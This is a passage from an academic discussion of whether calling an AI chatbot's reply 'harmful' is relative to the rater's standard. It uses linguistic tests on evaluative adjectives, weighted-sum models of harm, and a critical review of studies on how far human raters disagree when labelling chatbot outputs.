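Ana and Ben accept the same odds, have the same user in mind and make the same comparison. They still disagree about the last sentence of the full version, because they disagree about what makes someone worse off. Ana counts the hunger, dizziness and fear of fainting as setbacks. Ben thinks that the hunger, which the user has chosen, is part of a project the user values, and that a refusal would also set the user back by denying him a decision that was his to make. Ana and Ben may also weigh the same setbacks differently or set different thresholds for calling an output harmful.

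The counterfactual account doesn't settle who is right, because it doesn't specify what well-being is. Many philosophers regard this neutrality as a strength, but De Villiers-Botha (2018) argues in *Harm* that the account isn't really neutral, because people rely on views about well-being whenever they assess harm.

Norcross separates this kind of disagreement from a dispute about facts. In his example, a dying woman asks her partner whether he has ever cheated on her, and he has, many years earlier. Two observers agree that the truth would make her less happy and her beliefs more accurate. One thinks only experiences matter and prefers the lie, while the other thinks true beliefs are valuable in themselves and prefers the truth. Norcross thinks there is presumably a fact about which outcome is better, though he admits there is "certainly no easy way to discern that truth". So he isn't a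 relativist about values, even though he argues that context sets the comparison.

"Causes liver damage" leaves less room for this sort of dispute. Blood tests and scans can show whether a drug damages the liver, and doctors can agree about the results even if they disagree about what makes a life go well. Calling the drug harmful adds that the damage makes the patient worse off. "Harmful" therefore resembles what philosophers call thick terms, which describe and evaluate at once. In *Evaluative Adjectives*, Karczewska (2017) gives the example of "cruel", which conveys that somebody tends to inflict suffering for pleasure and that the speaker condemns it. In her view, "tasty" has no descriptive component.

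### What the linguistic tests suggest

One way linguists look for an evaluative part in a word's meaning is to use it with the verb "find", as Kennedy (2012) does in *Two Kinds of Subjectivity*. "Anna finds the tripe tasty" is fine, but "Anna finds the tripe vegetarian" sounds odd. "Consider" can be used with more words. An airline may consider a bag heavy and charge extra for it, but it would be strange to say that the airline finds the bag heavy. Kennedy concludes that "find" requires a word whose meaning includes a place for someone who judges a thing's quality. An uncertain threshold isn't enough, so "Anna finds Carla tall" sounds odd to Kennedy even though people can disagree about who counts as tall.

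A second test is to add a phrase beginning with "to" or "for" and check what role it gives the person named. A third is to add "in some respects" or "in every respect". *The Scale Structure of Moral Adjectives* (Faroldi and Soria Ruiz, 2017) uses this third test to identify words that combine several dimensions. A person can be healthy in some respects, such as blood pressure, and unhealthy in others, but can't be tall in some respects and not in others.

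The table applies all three tests to five words, taking "healthy" as said of a diet.

| Word | "I find it …" | "… to Ben" or "… for Ben" makes Ben | "… in some respects" |
|---|---|---|---|
| tasty | natural | the person whose taste counts | strained |
| healthy | strained | the person affected | natural |
| dangerous | fairly natural | the person at risk | natural |
| harmful | strained, except of words and images | the person harmed | natural |
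| helpful | natural | the person helped, who is often also the judge | natural |

These are intuitions about sentences, as is the published evidence behind the tests. Kennedy relies on his own sense of what sounds right, as do Faroldi and Soria Ruiz, and linguists' judgements differ. For example, Silk's *Evaluational Adjectives* describes teenagers arguing about a classmate's growth spurt, and Silk thinks one of them could naturally say "I find him tall". No experiment seems to have put "harmful" or "helpful" through these tests, so the last two rows could easily be wrong in places.

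The middle column matters most for the dispute about relativism. Kennedy notes that adding "for Beatrice" to "tasty" names the judge and makes the claim an objective one about Beatrice. Adding "to beginners" to "harmful" names the victims but not the judge, so Ana and Ben can still disagree about whether the reply is harmful to beginners. This is awkward for contextualists. They can plausibly treat "tasty" as short for "tasty to me", but they can't treat "harmful" as short for "harmful to me". They have to supply "by my standards", which people seldom say.

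The third test points to a source of confusion unrelated to taste. Faroldi and Soria Ruiz report a proposal by the linguist Galit Sassoon that "healthy" usually requires a person to do well in every respect, while doing badly in one is enough for "sick". That would explain why people say "perfectly healthy" and "slightly sick" but not "perfectly sick". "Harmful" seems to work like "sick", since people can call a reply "slightly harmful" or "perfectly harmless" but hardly "perfectly harmful". A rater who calls a reply harmful because of a single risk is then using the word normally, even if another rater is thinking of harm overall.

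"Harmful" also behaves more like "tasty" than like "tall" in comparisons. Kennedy thinks that if Anna says the tripe is tastier than the haggis and Beatrice denies it, neither need be wrong. A dispute about which of two people is taller, by contrast, has a right answer. Informed raters could similarly disagree about whether a small risk of fainting is more harmful than a larger risk of a sprained knee.

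MacFarlane's objection that objectivism makes taste judgements look reckless also has less force when applied to "harmful". Davies, in *Using “not tasty” at the Dinner Table*, quotes one of MacFarlane's odd-sounding examples: "I've never been able to stand the taste of durian. Might it be tasty?" The same question about harm isn't odd. A rater can say "I can't stand replies like this. Might it be harmless?" and then look for evidence, because disliking a reply doesn't settle whether it is harmful.

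Davies argues that even "not tasty" sometimes works this way. In families where everyone has to eat what is on the plate, a child who says the food isn't tasty will probably be asked "What's wrong with it?" The child then has to name a defect, such as soggy pastry, or back down and say "Nothing, I just don't like it." Raters who call a reply harmful are nearly always in this position. If Ana couldn't name anything bad that might happen to the user, she would have to withdraw the label, or at least change it to "unpleasant".

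"Helpful" is closer to "tasty" in this respect. A user who has just fixed a tap with the chatbot's instructions can say "I found that helpful" with some authority, but that authority is limited because people can feel helped by confident advice that turns out to be false. A developer can ask users whether they felt helped, but their answers will be reports about themselves and won't settle whether the advice did them any good.

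None of this proves that verdicts of harm are relative. Silk groups "tasty" with moral words and words for probability because all of them depend on a perspective from which people evaluate things, but argues that this shared grammar doesn't make the subjects matters of taste. A dispute about how probable rain is may still have a correct answer. Nor would it prove that verdicts of harm aren't relative if "harmful" sounded odd after "find". Kennedy thinks "green" sounds odd there because people assume that everyone sees colours in much the same way, so its use presupposes a normal observer. "Harmful" might sound odd for a similar reason, and the assumption that people share a view of harm could be false.

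### A lethal dose and a crude joke

Objectivists can argue that to harm people is to make their lives go worse for them, and that how well someone's life goes is a fact about that person, which raters can get wrong. Suppose a chatbot says that a lethal dose of a painkiller is safe, and a user who wants to live takes it and dies. He has lost the experiences he would have enjoyed, the plans he cared about and his health, so nearly every theory of well-being counts this as a grave harm. A rater who knew all this and labelled the reply harmless would seem to be making a mistake, whatever standard she cited.

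Objectivists add that harder cases differ only in how difficult the answer is to find. They can point to smoking. We now say that cigarettes were harmful in 1930 and people didn't know it, not that they were harmless by the standards of the time.

The relativist can accept the facts about the lethal dose but reject the objectivist's explanation of them. "Harmful" is true of that reply as assessed by anyone whose standard gives weight to an unwanted death, which is practically everyone. The cigarette case doesn't help the objectivist much either, because people in 1930 already thought that lung cancer was bad for them, and it was knowledge of lung disease that changed. To refute relativism about Ana and Ben's dispute, an objectivist needs a case in which people knew all the consequences and were still wrong about whether they amounted to harm. Candidates include slaveholders who knew exactly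 what they inflicted and denied that it mattered. Relativists can condemn that denial by their own standards, but they have to say that it was true as assessed by the slaveholders' standards, which many people will find hard to accept.

A crude joke supports the relativist better than the lethal dose does. Suppose a user asks for a dirty limerick, reads it alone, winces and forgets it. One rater calls it harmless because a moment's distaste isn't a setback of any kind. Another calls it harmful because it demeans women, and being demeaned is a harm even to those who never hear of it. More details about the user, the odds and the alternatives won't settle the disagreement, since the raters don't make conflicting predictions. An objectivist can still hold that being demeaned either does or doesn't make a person's life go worse. But almost any theory of well-being counts death from the lethal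 dose as a loss, while here objectivists have to defend a particular theory before they can say which rater is wrong.

The fasting reply shares features with both cases. Ana and Ben would both call a cracked skull a harm. But they disagree about whether a competent adult loses anything when a chatbot declines to help him take a small risk, and they can't settle that with a medical study.

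## Do raters disagree about the order of answers or only about the cut-off?

Two raters who label the fasting reply differently may still agree about which replies are worse than others. Ana might have a lower cut-off for "harmful" on a scale that she and Ben share. Or they might rank some replies in opposite orders. The difference matters for relativism because objectivists can let the cut-off for "harmful" vary with the setting, as it does for "tall", but they can't accept two equally correct rankings.

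### "Tall" and "more beautiful"

Suppose two people know that a woman is 175 centimetres tall, and only one of them calls her tall. Kennedy thinks that neither has to be mistaken, even if both are comparing her with other women, because nothing fixes exactly where "tall" begins. If they disagree instead about whether she is taller than another woman, one of them is wrong, and they can find out which by measuring both women.

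"Beautiful" is different, because two people can keep disagreeing about which of two pictures is more beautiful, and there is nothing to measure. Kennedy concludes that subjectivity has two sources. Uncertainty about the threshold affects "tall" but not "taller", while the assessment of a thing's qualities affects "more beautiful" as much as "beautiful".

Some words can be used in either way. In one of Kennedy's examples, the flight from Chicago to Tokyo takes about 13 hours and the flight to Hong Kong nearly 16. A passenger who flew economy to Tokyo and first class to Hong Kong might still call the Tokyo flight longer, meaning it felt longer. "More harmful" may also have two uses. If raters agree to count only the expected number of injuries, there is a correct ranking, even if it is hard to find. If they rank replies by overall harm, they also have to decide how much each kind of harm matters.

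### Weights and thresholds

Linguists often model such words as a weighted sum. A rater scores an answer on several dimensions, multiplies each score by the weight that dimension has for her, and adds the results. With two dimensions:

total harm = (weight of danger × danger score) + (weight of insult × insult score)

A rater calls an answer harmful if its total weighted score is above her threshold, so raters can disagree because their weights or their thresholds differ. Solt (2018), in *Multidimensionality, Subjectivity and Scales*, quotes an example from McNally and Stojanovic in which two people disagree about which of two patients is healthier because one gives more weight to the heart and the other to the immune system.

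Suppose a man asks a chatbot how to clear his gutters. Answer X politely tells him to stand on the top rung of a ladder. Answer Y suggests a safer method but mocks him for asking. X scores 6 for danger and 1 for insult, and Y scores 2 for danger and 6 for insult. Three raters, Ana, Ben and Carla, accept all four scores but have different standards.

| Rater | Weights (danger, insult) | Total for X | Total for Y | Threshold | Calls harmful |
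|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.8, 0.2 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 4 | X only |
| Ben | 0.8, 0.2 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 6 | neither |
| Carla | 0.3, 0.7 | 2.5 | 4.8 | 4 | Y only |

Ana and Ben agree that X is worse than Y, and disagree only about whether X is bad enough to be called harmful. Carla thinks Y is worse. Anyone who saw only the labels for X would group Ben with Carla, since both chose "not harmful", even though Ben ranks the answers as Ana does.

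Raters can also agree on an order with different weights. With these scores, anyone who gives danger more than five ninths of the total weight will rank X as worse, so a rater who gives it 0.6 will agree with one who gives it 0.9. If X had been more insulting than Y as well as more dangerous, Carla would have agreed too. Different weights can reverse the order only when each answer is worse than the other in some respect.

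Dimensions can also be multiplied instead of added. Sassoon, in *Tests of scale structure theory in dimensional and multidimensional adjectives*, suggests this for words like "healthy", because one life-threatening disease makes a person unhealthy however well the rest of the body works. Suppose two replies are scored from 0 to 1 for how safe they are for the user's body and for his feelings. One reply scores 0.2 and 1.0, and the other scores 0.5 on both. The first has the higher average, 0.6 against 0.5, but the lower product, 0.20 against 0.25. A rater who averages will therefore call the first reply safer, while one who multiplies will call the second safer, even if both think the two dimensions are equally important. Multiplying seems closer to how people would judge the reply about the lethal dose of painkiller, since no amount of courtesy would make up for the danger.

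Ana and Ben probably disagree about the order of answers in the fasting case, as well as the cut-off. They would both say that the plan is worse without its warnings. But Ben might well call a flat refusal more harmful than the fasting reply, because he thinks a refusal denies the user a decision that is the user's to make, while Ana would call the fasting reply more harmful.

### Which comparisons do people treat as matters of opinion?

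Solt tested whether people recognise this difference between words. The 91 participants, native English speakers recruited online in the United States, read short disagreements that together covered 35 adjectives. In one, a speaker says that Tommy's shirt is dirtier than his brother Billy's, and another answers that Billy's is dirtier. For each one, participants decided whether one speaker had to be mistaken or the question was "a matter of opinion". Every disagreement was about a comparison, so the answers couldn't depend on where a word's threshold lies.

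The adjectives fell into three groups:

- **Fact:** participants almost always said that only one speaker could be right about words such as "tall", "old", "expensive" and "full".
- **Opinion:** they almost always chose "a matter of opinion" for words such as "beautiful", "tasty", "good" and "intelligent".
- **Mixed:** they were divided over words such as "dirty", "sharp", "rough" and "salty".

Solt explains the first group by measurement. People can measure height in centimetres and fullness in per cent, and everyone agrees on the order of the numbers. "Dirty" has no such unit. One shirt may be clean except for a grass stain, and another slightly dingy all over. Which is dirtier depends on what the shirt is for and which kind of dirt matters, and even one person may be unable to decide. Solt thinks a weighted sum of features is the wrong model for "beautiful". A picture's colour and line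 are reasons for finding it beautiful, but judging it beautiful also requires somebody's response to it.

Solt didn't test "harmful" or "helpful". The slides of an earlier talk on the experiment, Solt (2015), *Multidimensionality, subjectivity and scales*, group "safe" and "dangerous" with the mixed words, based on intuition rather than data. If "harmful" is also a mixed word, raters could settle some disputes about order by agreeing on what the chatbot is for. Carla might give insults less weight if she learned that the users were professional roofers. If "harmful" is more like "bad", which was in the opinion group, knowing the chatbot's purpose may not be enough to settle those disputes.

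The experiment can't show that rankings are true only relative to a standard. Someone might choose "a matter of opinion" because they think that both speakers are right, that neither is, or that nobody could ever find out. An objectivist can also say that a correct set of weights exists but people haven't discovered it.

### When raters rank alike and score differently

Raters can agree on the order of harms but differ in how high they rate them. *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) studied how language models harm disabled users, for instance by telling a blind person to touch a hot pan to check whether an egg is done. Four annotators, with experience of disability among them, rated how harmful each of 175 prompts was from 1 to 5. Each annotator's median rating fell between 2 and 4, with both extremes represented, but they ranked the categories of harm in almost the same order, with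 a rank correlation of 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match.

The annotators agreed much less about the models' responses. Two of them labelled each of 525 responses as harmful or safe, and they disagreed about 143. Kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, averaged 0.31.

The correlation of 0.99 is for categories of prompts, not for individual responses, so it doesn't show that the annotators agreed about the order of the responses and disagreed only about the cut-off. Each category contained at least ten prompts, and two people can agree about the averages while ranking many of the individual prompts differently. Kim and colleagues also report that each annotator gave the highest ratings to the categories closest to their own disability, which is hard to reconcile with nearly identical rankings unless the differences were small.

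The low kappa doesn't show that the annotators disagreed about order, either. Suppose two raters rank 100 responses identically, but one calls the worst 10 harmful and the other calls the worst 40 harmful. They agree on 70 labels. Chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.58, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.29. Different thresholds alone can therefore produce a kappa as low as the one in *DisaBench*, and so can different weights or careless reading.

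The results for separate categories are more informative. Kappa was 0.09 for pity and 0.18 for erasure (ignoring a disability where it is relevant), and highest for physical harm and stereotyping. Kim and colleagues infer that disabled people themselves disagree about what counts as harmful pity or erasure, since the same instructions produced agreement in other categories. That is plausible, but the responses in the pity and erasure categories may just have been closer to the annotators' cut-offs.

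Other studies find that most disagreements are small. In *FIGS* (2026), trained raters scored chatbots for sycophancy (flattering users or giving in to them) on a four-point scale. They gave exactly the same score only a little over half the time, but 91.9 per cent of their scores were within one point of each other, compared with 62.5 per cent expected if they had chosen evenly at random. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern for ratings of harm. For several of the models tested, most disagreements were between neighbouring categories, which the paper interprets as raters agreeing on the order but using different cut-offs.

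However, scores that differ by only one point are weak evidence that raters order the answers the same way. If one rater gives X a 2 and Y a 3, and another gives X a 3 and Y a 2, their scores for each answer differ by only one point, but they rank the answers in opposite orders.

When one rater is always harsher than the others, the disagreement is more easily explained by a difference in cut-off. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), experts rated chatbots' replies about mental health. One expert gave the lowest ratings for qualities such as empathy and the highest for potential harm. The paper concludes that the experts had fundamentally different frameworks. They may have, but a rater who was only stricter than the others would produce the same pattern.

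Disputes at the boundary between two labels can also arise because raters define the labels differently. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined posts labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. In 42.6 per cent of the disputed posts in the test set, the annotators disagreed only over whether the post was "hate speech" or "offensive". The paper suggests that they had different thresholds for severity. But one annotator may reserve "hate speech" for attacks on a group while another uses it for any sufficiently vicious insult, and those two would rank some posts differently.

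### What comparing two answers removes

Asking raters which of two answers is better has an advantage: a harsh rater and a lenient one can make the same choice. Bramley (2007), in *Paired Comparison Methods*, explains this using British school exams, where judges compared pairs of candidates' scripts from different exam boards. It mattered only which script a judge thought was better, not how good the judge thought either one was.

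In the gutter example, a rater can compare X with Y using only the difference between the two answers' totals. For Ana and Ben, that is 5.0 − 2.8 = 2.2, so both pick X as the more harmful answer. Their thresholds of 4 and 6 don't affect the comparison. For Carla, the difference is 2.5 − 4.8 = −2.3, so she picks Y. Comparing the answers removes the disagreement between Ana and Ben but not their disagreement with Carla, which comes from the weights.

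Thresholds can matter again if raters may also answer "about the same" or "much better" when comparing two answers, because each rater then has to decide how big a difference must be to count as better or much better.

If raters disagree mostly because their thresholds differ, they should agree more when they compare answers than when they score them one at a time. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this with 33 graduate students and 720 pairs of answers from the dataset published by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic. The students rated each answer's quality from 1 to 5. On another occasion, they saw the same answers in pairs and said whether one was better and, if so, which one and by how much. Two students judged each item, and the instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

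| What the two students' agreement was measured on | Answers rated singly | Answers compared |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical score (weighted kappa) | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Which answer is better (weighted kappa) | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that comparisons produce better data, but neither row isolates the effect of removing thresholds. In the bottom row, they inferred each student's preference from that student's two separate ratings, and subtracting one rating from the other already cancels out most of the student's strictness. In the top row, the single ratings covered good and bad answers to many different questions, which are probably easier to tell apart than two answers to the same question. The comparisons could have removed a real source of disagreement and still produced a lower kappa because the task was harder.

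There was still plenty of disagreement in the study when thresholds no longer mattered. When the students compared answers directly, two of them made the same choice only 59 per cent of the time. The strongly disputed items also changed with the format, overlapping by only about 25 per cent. We would expect some change under the weighted-sum model. Ana and Ben disagree about X when they label it but not when they compare it with Y, while two raters who call both answers harmless may disagree about which is worse.

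People are also inconsistent with themselves, so not all the remaining disagreement comes from different weights. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in only 68 per cent of them. The figure was 73.9 per cent where they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6 per cent where they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but two people with the same weights could evidently disagree quite often.

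Comparisons did improve agreement in a study of art. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each type of painting. The experts both scored the paintings from 1 to 5 and compared them with each other. When each expert's judgements were turned into a ranking, agreement between the rankings was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores, where 1 is perfect agreement.

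Removing thresholds can't be the whole explanation, because an expert who gives every painting a low score can still rank the paintings in the same order as everyone else. The five-point scale may have been part of the problem, because an expert scoring 50 paintings must give many of them the same score, while comparisons can separate them. That advantage would be smaller for raters who see only two answers to each question.

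Comparisons also leave out information that developers need. Comparisons only put the paintings in order, so Zhao and colleagues still used scores that experts agreed on to define what a 1 or a 5 meant. Bramley describes a similar problem with exams. Judges could find that one board's scripts were better than another's, but the studies weren't designed to show how far either board should move its grade boundaries.

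## How can different standards be told apart from mistakes?

Asking raters to compare two answers cancels out differences in strictness, but much disagreement remains, and different values are only one possible reason for it. The example of Ana and Ben excludes other reasons by assumption, but a developer who finds that raters disagree on a label in a real dataset has to rule them out by testing.

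### Six reasons for a split label

In *Beyond Consensus*, Xu and Jurgens (2026) survey more than 110 works on disagreement between raters. They trace it to the material, the task or the people, and separate systematic causes from random ones. Six causes of disagreement about harm are worth distinguishing because each needs a different check.

| Cause | How it could split the label on the fasting reply | Check | Result that points to this cause |
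|---|---|---|---|
| A slip | One rater misses the warnings | Show the reply again later | The rater changes the label and admits the oversight |
| Missing information | One pictures a healthy adult, the other a teenager | State who the user is | The labels converge |
| Unclear instructions | One takes "harmful" to mean "could hurt someone", the other "will probably hurt the user" | Rewrite the guideline | The labels converge |
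| An ambiguous output | The plan says "add salt as needed", and the raters read different amounts into it | Ask each rater to paraphrase the advice | The paraphrases differ |
| An answer made up on the spot | One rater has no settled view and goes by whatever comes to mind | Repeat the item, then reword it | The label changes for no reason the rater can give |
| Different standards | Ana minds a small risk of collapse more than Ben does | Let the raters discuss it, once the other checks are done | They agree about everything else and still disagree about the label |

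A single fact can settle an apparent disagreement about values. In *Just a Strange Pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) studied 5,372 comments by people rating AI-generated images for harm. One commenter found an image "Scary without knowing it is paint" and thought most people would assume it was blood. A rater who sees blood is judging a different scene from one who sees paint. Wang and colleagues also found that the rating guidelines influenced which images people flagged and what moral reasons they gave.

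*Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes texts that lack information from texts that people can fully understand and still judge differently. Whether a post containing a reclaimed slur is hate speech depends on who wrote it, so identifying the writer may settle the label. Readers can understand "I hate boomers" without more context, but they disagree about whether a generation can be a target of hate speech.

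Raters can also answer different questions without noticing. In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023), people labelled whether one sentence followed from another and explained their choices. They often judged different parts of what the sentence conveyed. In 16 cases they chose the same label for very different reasons.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* that repeating an item won't reveal that raters understand a word differently. If one rater always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and another always takes it to mean "emotionally supportive", each will repeat their own label every time. The developer has to ask them what they think the word means, or reword the guideline.

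Discussion should come last because it can bring a missed warning to light but can also wear down a rater who is outnumbered. Developers can guard against this by recording each label before and after the discussion, along with the reason for any change. The reasons help distinguish a rater who corrected a mistake, such as missing the warning, from one who only deferred to the majority.

Asking raters to review their labels can reveal many mistakes. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four raters labelled 500 pairs of sentences, again for whether one followed from the other, and gave reasons, then reviewed their own labels and each other's. They found errors of their own on 37.6 per cent of the pairs and rejected a colleague's label on 51.6 per cent. The researchers chose pairs that earlier raters had disagreed about, so the rates would probably be lower elsewhere. But a developer who treated every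 disagreement as a difference in standards would have included many labels that the raters themselves no longer accepted.

### Four raters score three replies twice

Suppose four raters score three replies, P, Q and R, from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very harmful), and score them again a month later.

| Rater | First scores (P, Q, R) | Second scores (P, Q, R) | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 4, 2 | 5, 4, 2 | stable |
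| B | 4, 3, 1 | 4, 3, 1 | stable, with A's order at a lower level |
| C | 2, 4, 5 | 2, 4, 5 | stable, with A's order reversed |
| D | 5, 2, 4 | 2, 4, 5 | unstable |

Lowering B's threshold for "harmful" by one point would make B's labels match A's, but no change of threshold would make C's labels match A's.

In the second round, D's scores match C's exactly. A developer who had run only that round would conclude that C and D share a standard and that A has a different one. But D's scores from both rounds together don't support any conclusion about D's standard. D might have been guessing, or might have changed standards between rounds, as Ben did between March and September. A third round would help tell which, because if D changed standards, D should give 2, 4, 5 again and be able to explain why.

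Three replies are too few for a reliable test. A rater who ranked them at random would repeat the same order one time in six, and an attentive rater might remember the earlier scores. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating at least 15 to 20 items per rater, with at least 20 other items in between.

*Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022) shows how a retest can separate stable differences from noise. Five raters scored 60 ambiguous images a second time. The rank correlation between a rater's two sets of scores averaged 0.788, and the correlation between different raters was about 0.67. Two raters with identical standards could therefore be expected to reach only about 0.79, the same level at which one rater agrees with their own earlier scores. Most of the shortfall from perfect agreement was noise, and the remaining gap of about 0.12 could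 reflect lasting differences between people. These figures are rough because there were only five raters. Xu and Jurgens cite a larger comparison in which people gave inconsistent answers about a quarter of the time across four language tasks.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable scores in PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbots' replies from 1 to 100. They found 44 cases in which someone had scored the same reply to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. They thought the rater had no real opinion in 25 of these cases. One person gave a chatbot's ordinary reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

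They attributed another 14 cases to answers made up on the spot. For example, one person scored a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and later 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four cases looked like slips or confusion about the task, such as a score of 47 for a reply that just repeated the prompt. The last case seemed to reflect a real but unsettled opinion.

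The 44 cases don't show how common instability is, since the researchers selected them for being unstable. The sorting also depends on the researchers' view of what people can have opinions about. They assumed nobody could have a reason to score the same greeting differently on different days, but a rater might have done so because they had just seen a livelier greeting.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

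*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* is the most detailed attempt to explain why experts disagree about AI replies. The researchers wrote prompts about problems such as suicidal thoughts, hallucinations and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and collected 360 replies from four language models. Three psychiatrists practised together for 90 minutes with a rubric of eight factors, each scored from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). Each psychiatrist then rated every reply alone.

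The three psychiatrists agreed poorly on every factor. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between replies, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and researchers usually want at least 0.40. The figures are low partly because the replies were similar. If nearly all the replies are fairly good, small disagreements between raters outweigh the real differences in quality. A typical score was about half a point from the psychiatrists' average.

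That distance was 0.598 for replies that might support suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for those that might support self-harm, compared with 0.461 for ADHD. The researchers identify suicide and self-harm as the most disputed topics, although the distance was slightly larger, at 0.602, for replies that might reinforce hallucinations.

The psychiatrists agreed least on "boundaries", meaning how clearly a reply conveys the limits of what an AI can do. Krippendorff's alpha was −0.203, which is worse than chance. The researchers infer that when one psychiatrist scored a reply high, the others scored it low, but alpha can be negative without this pattern. If one rater gave every reply a 4 and another gave every reply a 2, alpha would be close to −1, even though neither rater ranked any reply above another. The boundaries scores came close to this. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, including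 163 of the 170 that a colleague gave a 4.

The psychiatrist who gave the same score 332 times was not guessing. Interviews showed that this psychiatrist gave a high score only if the reply explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, while the colleague was satisfied if the reply didn't pretend to be therapy and suggested professional help.

The researchers found three approaches among the psychiatrists. One asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. Another asked whether it would lead the person to seek help, so a safe but cold reply could fail. The psychiatrist with the strict view of boundaries wanted replies to fit the user's culture and circumstances.

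The interviews support the researchers' conclusion that the psychiatrists worked within different frameworks, but they also contain evidence of other causes of disagreement. One is missing information, since the psychiatrist who cared most about help-seeking said that raters had to imagine the user and might imagine different people. Whether a cold reply makes people close the chat is a factual question that a study of users could answer.

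The rubric may also have caused some of the disagreement. It asked for a "clear role statement" for a 4 on boundaries, so on a literal reading the strict psychiatrist was following the rubric and the lenient one wasn't. It would have helped to score separately whether the reply states that it comes from an AI, which anyone can check by reading it, and whether it needed to.

On the printed scale for harm, 5 meant "no foreseeable harm". The strict psychiatrist gave the highest average scores for both the severity and the likelihood of harm, 4.73 and 4.78, and the researchers take this to mean that this psychiatrist saw the most danger. If the psychiatrist followed the printed scale, the scores mean that he or she saw the least. Strictness alone then couldn't explain the scores, because the same person was the most lenient about harm and the harshest about empathy. If the researchers are right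 about what the psychiatrist meant, the psychiatrist used the scale upside down for hundreds of ratings, a mistake that would be as consistent as a different standard.

The psychiatrists rated each reply only once, so nobody knows how consistently each would have rated the same reply. They also didn't try to settle their differences afterwards. The researchers doubt that this would have worked, because one psychiatrist would have had to give up a clinical philosophy, and they worry that longer discussion produces conformity. Both concerns are reasonable, but a discussion could still have separated disagreements about users and the rubric from disagreements about what a good reply should do.

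### A hundred raters and 150 prompts

Three people are too few to show how standards vary across a population. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, asked 100 people in the United States to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The example given for 0 was a question about the weather in Seattle, and the example for 100 was one about trafficking children. The prompts were requests to a chatbot, shown without replies. A language model had written 11 versions of each of several thousand requests, from benign to plainly harmful, and the researchers chose 150, mostly from the middle of that range.

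People disagreed most about prompts of moderate to fairly high harm. One was a question about which objects the academic literature most often documents in cases of self-harm. Either a student or someone in danger might ask that, so part of the disagreement may again come from people imagining different users.

Li and colleagues then tested what predicted the scores. Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved crime or harm to children, explained 27.3 per cent of the variation. Traits of the raters explained 2.3 per cent, or 6.9 per cent when the analysis also included combinations of traits. Raters who had encountered more abuse online or used social media more tended to give higher scores, while those who were male, liberal or more educated tended to give lower ones.

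Some of the raters' traits also changed how much a feature affected the scores. For instance, the effect of harm to children varied with race, sexual orientation and politics. We would expect this if people weighed the same considerations differently, but the effects were small. A developer who knew only a rater's age, politics and education would know very little about that rater's standard.

A rater's own past scores were more useful. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 one person's scores for 100 prompts and had it predict that person's scores for the other 50. Its predictions were off by an average of 19.6 points on the 100-point scale. When they gave it the group's average scores instead, the average error was 25.4 points, only slightly better than the 26.3 with no examples. Random guesses were off by 38.6 points.

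The improvement shows that people's scores follow patterns that carry over to new prompts, as pure noise would not, but it doesn't show what those patterns are. In the four-rater example, a model could predict B's scores much better just by learning that B scores everything a point lower than A. Part of the gain in *PluriHarms* could likewise come from learning which participants tend to give high scores. The remaining error of almost 20 points is also hard to interpret. Some of it may be the participants' own inconsistency, which can't be measured because they never rated a prompt twice.

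### Removing the inconsistent raters

A developer might want to drop raters who are unstable. Ghafouri and colleagues tried this with the *PluriHarms* ratings. They gave each rater an inconsistency score, then repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took a majority vote on whether the prompt was harmful, with a rating of 50 as the threshold. They report that dropping the more inconsistent half of the raters changed the majority label for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

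The appendix gives lower figures. Using only the more consistent half of the raters, instead of all of them, changed the label on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11.3 per cent. Using only the less consistent half changed it on 11, or 7.3 per cent. Together these come to 28 prompts, almost exactly the headline figure of 18.6 per cent, so that figure may be the sum of both comparisons rather than the effect of removing inconsistent raters. Since the dataset favours borderline prompts, some labels would probably flip with any change of raters.

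A larger problem is what "inconsistent" means here. Since the participants rated each prompt once, the researchers couldn't check whether anyone repeated a score. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how widely each person's scores varied within a theme:

inconsistency = variance of the person's scores within the theme / variance expected if the same number of that person's scores were drawn at random

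A low ratio means that the person gave similar scores to all the prompts on a theme. But prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are, and *PluriHarms* deliberately includes a range. Suppose five prompts about cruelty to animals run from mild to appalling. One rater thinks the subject should be off limits and gives all five a 90, for a variance of 0. Another gives them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, for a variance of 800. If the second rater's scores vary about as much across the whole dataset, that rater's ratio is about 1, which the researchers interpret as a sign of weak or absent preferences. Yet the second rater has attended to the differences between the prompts, and both raters might give the same scores if asked again next month.

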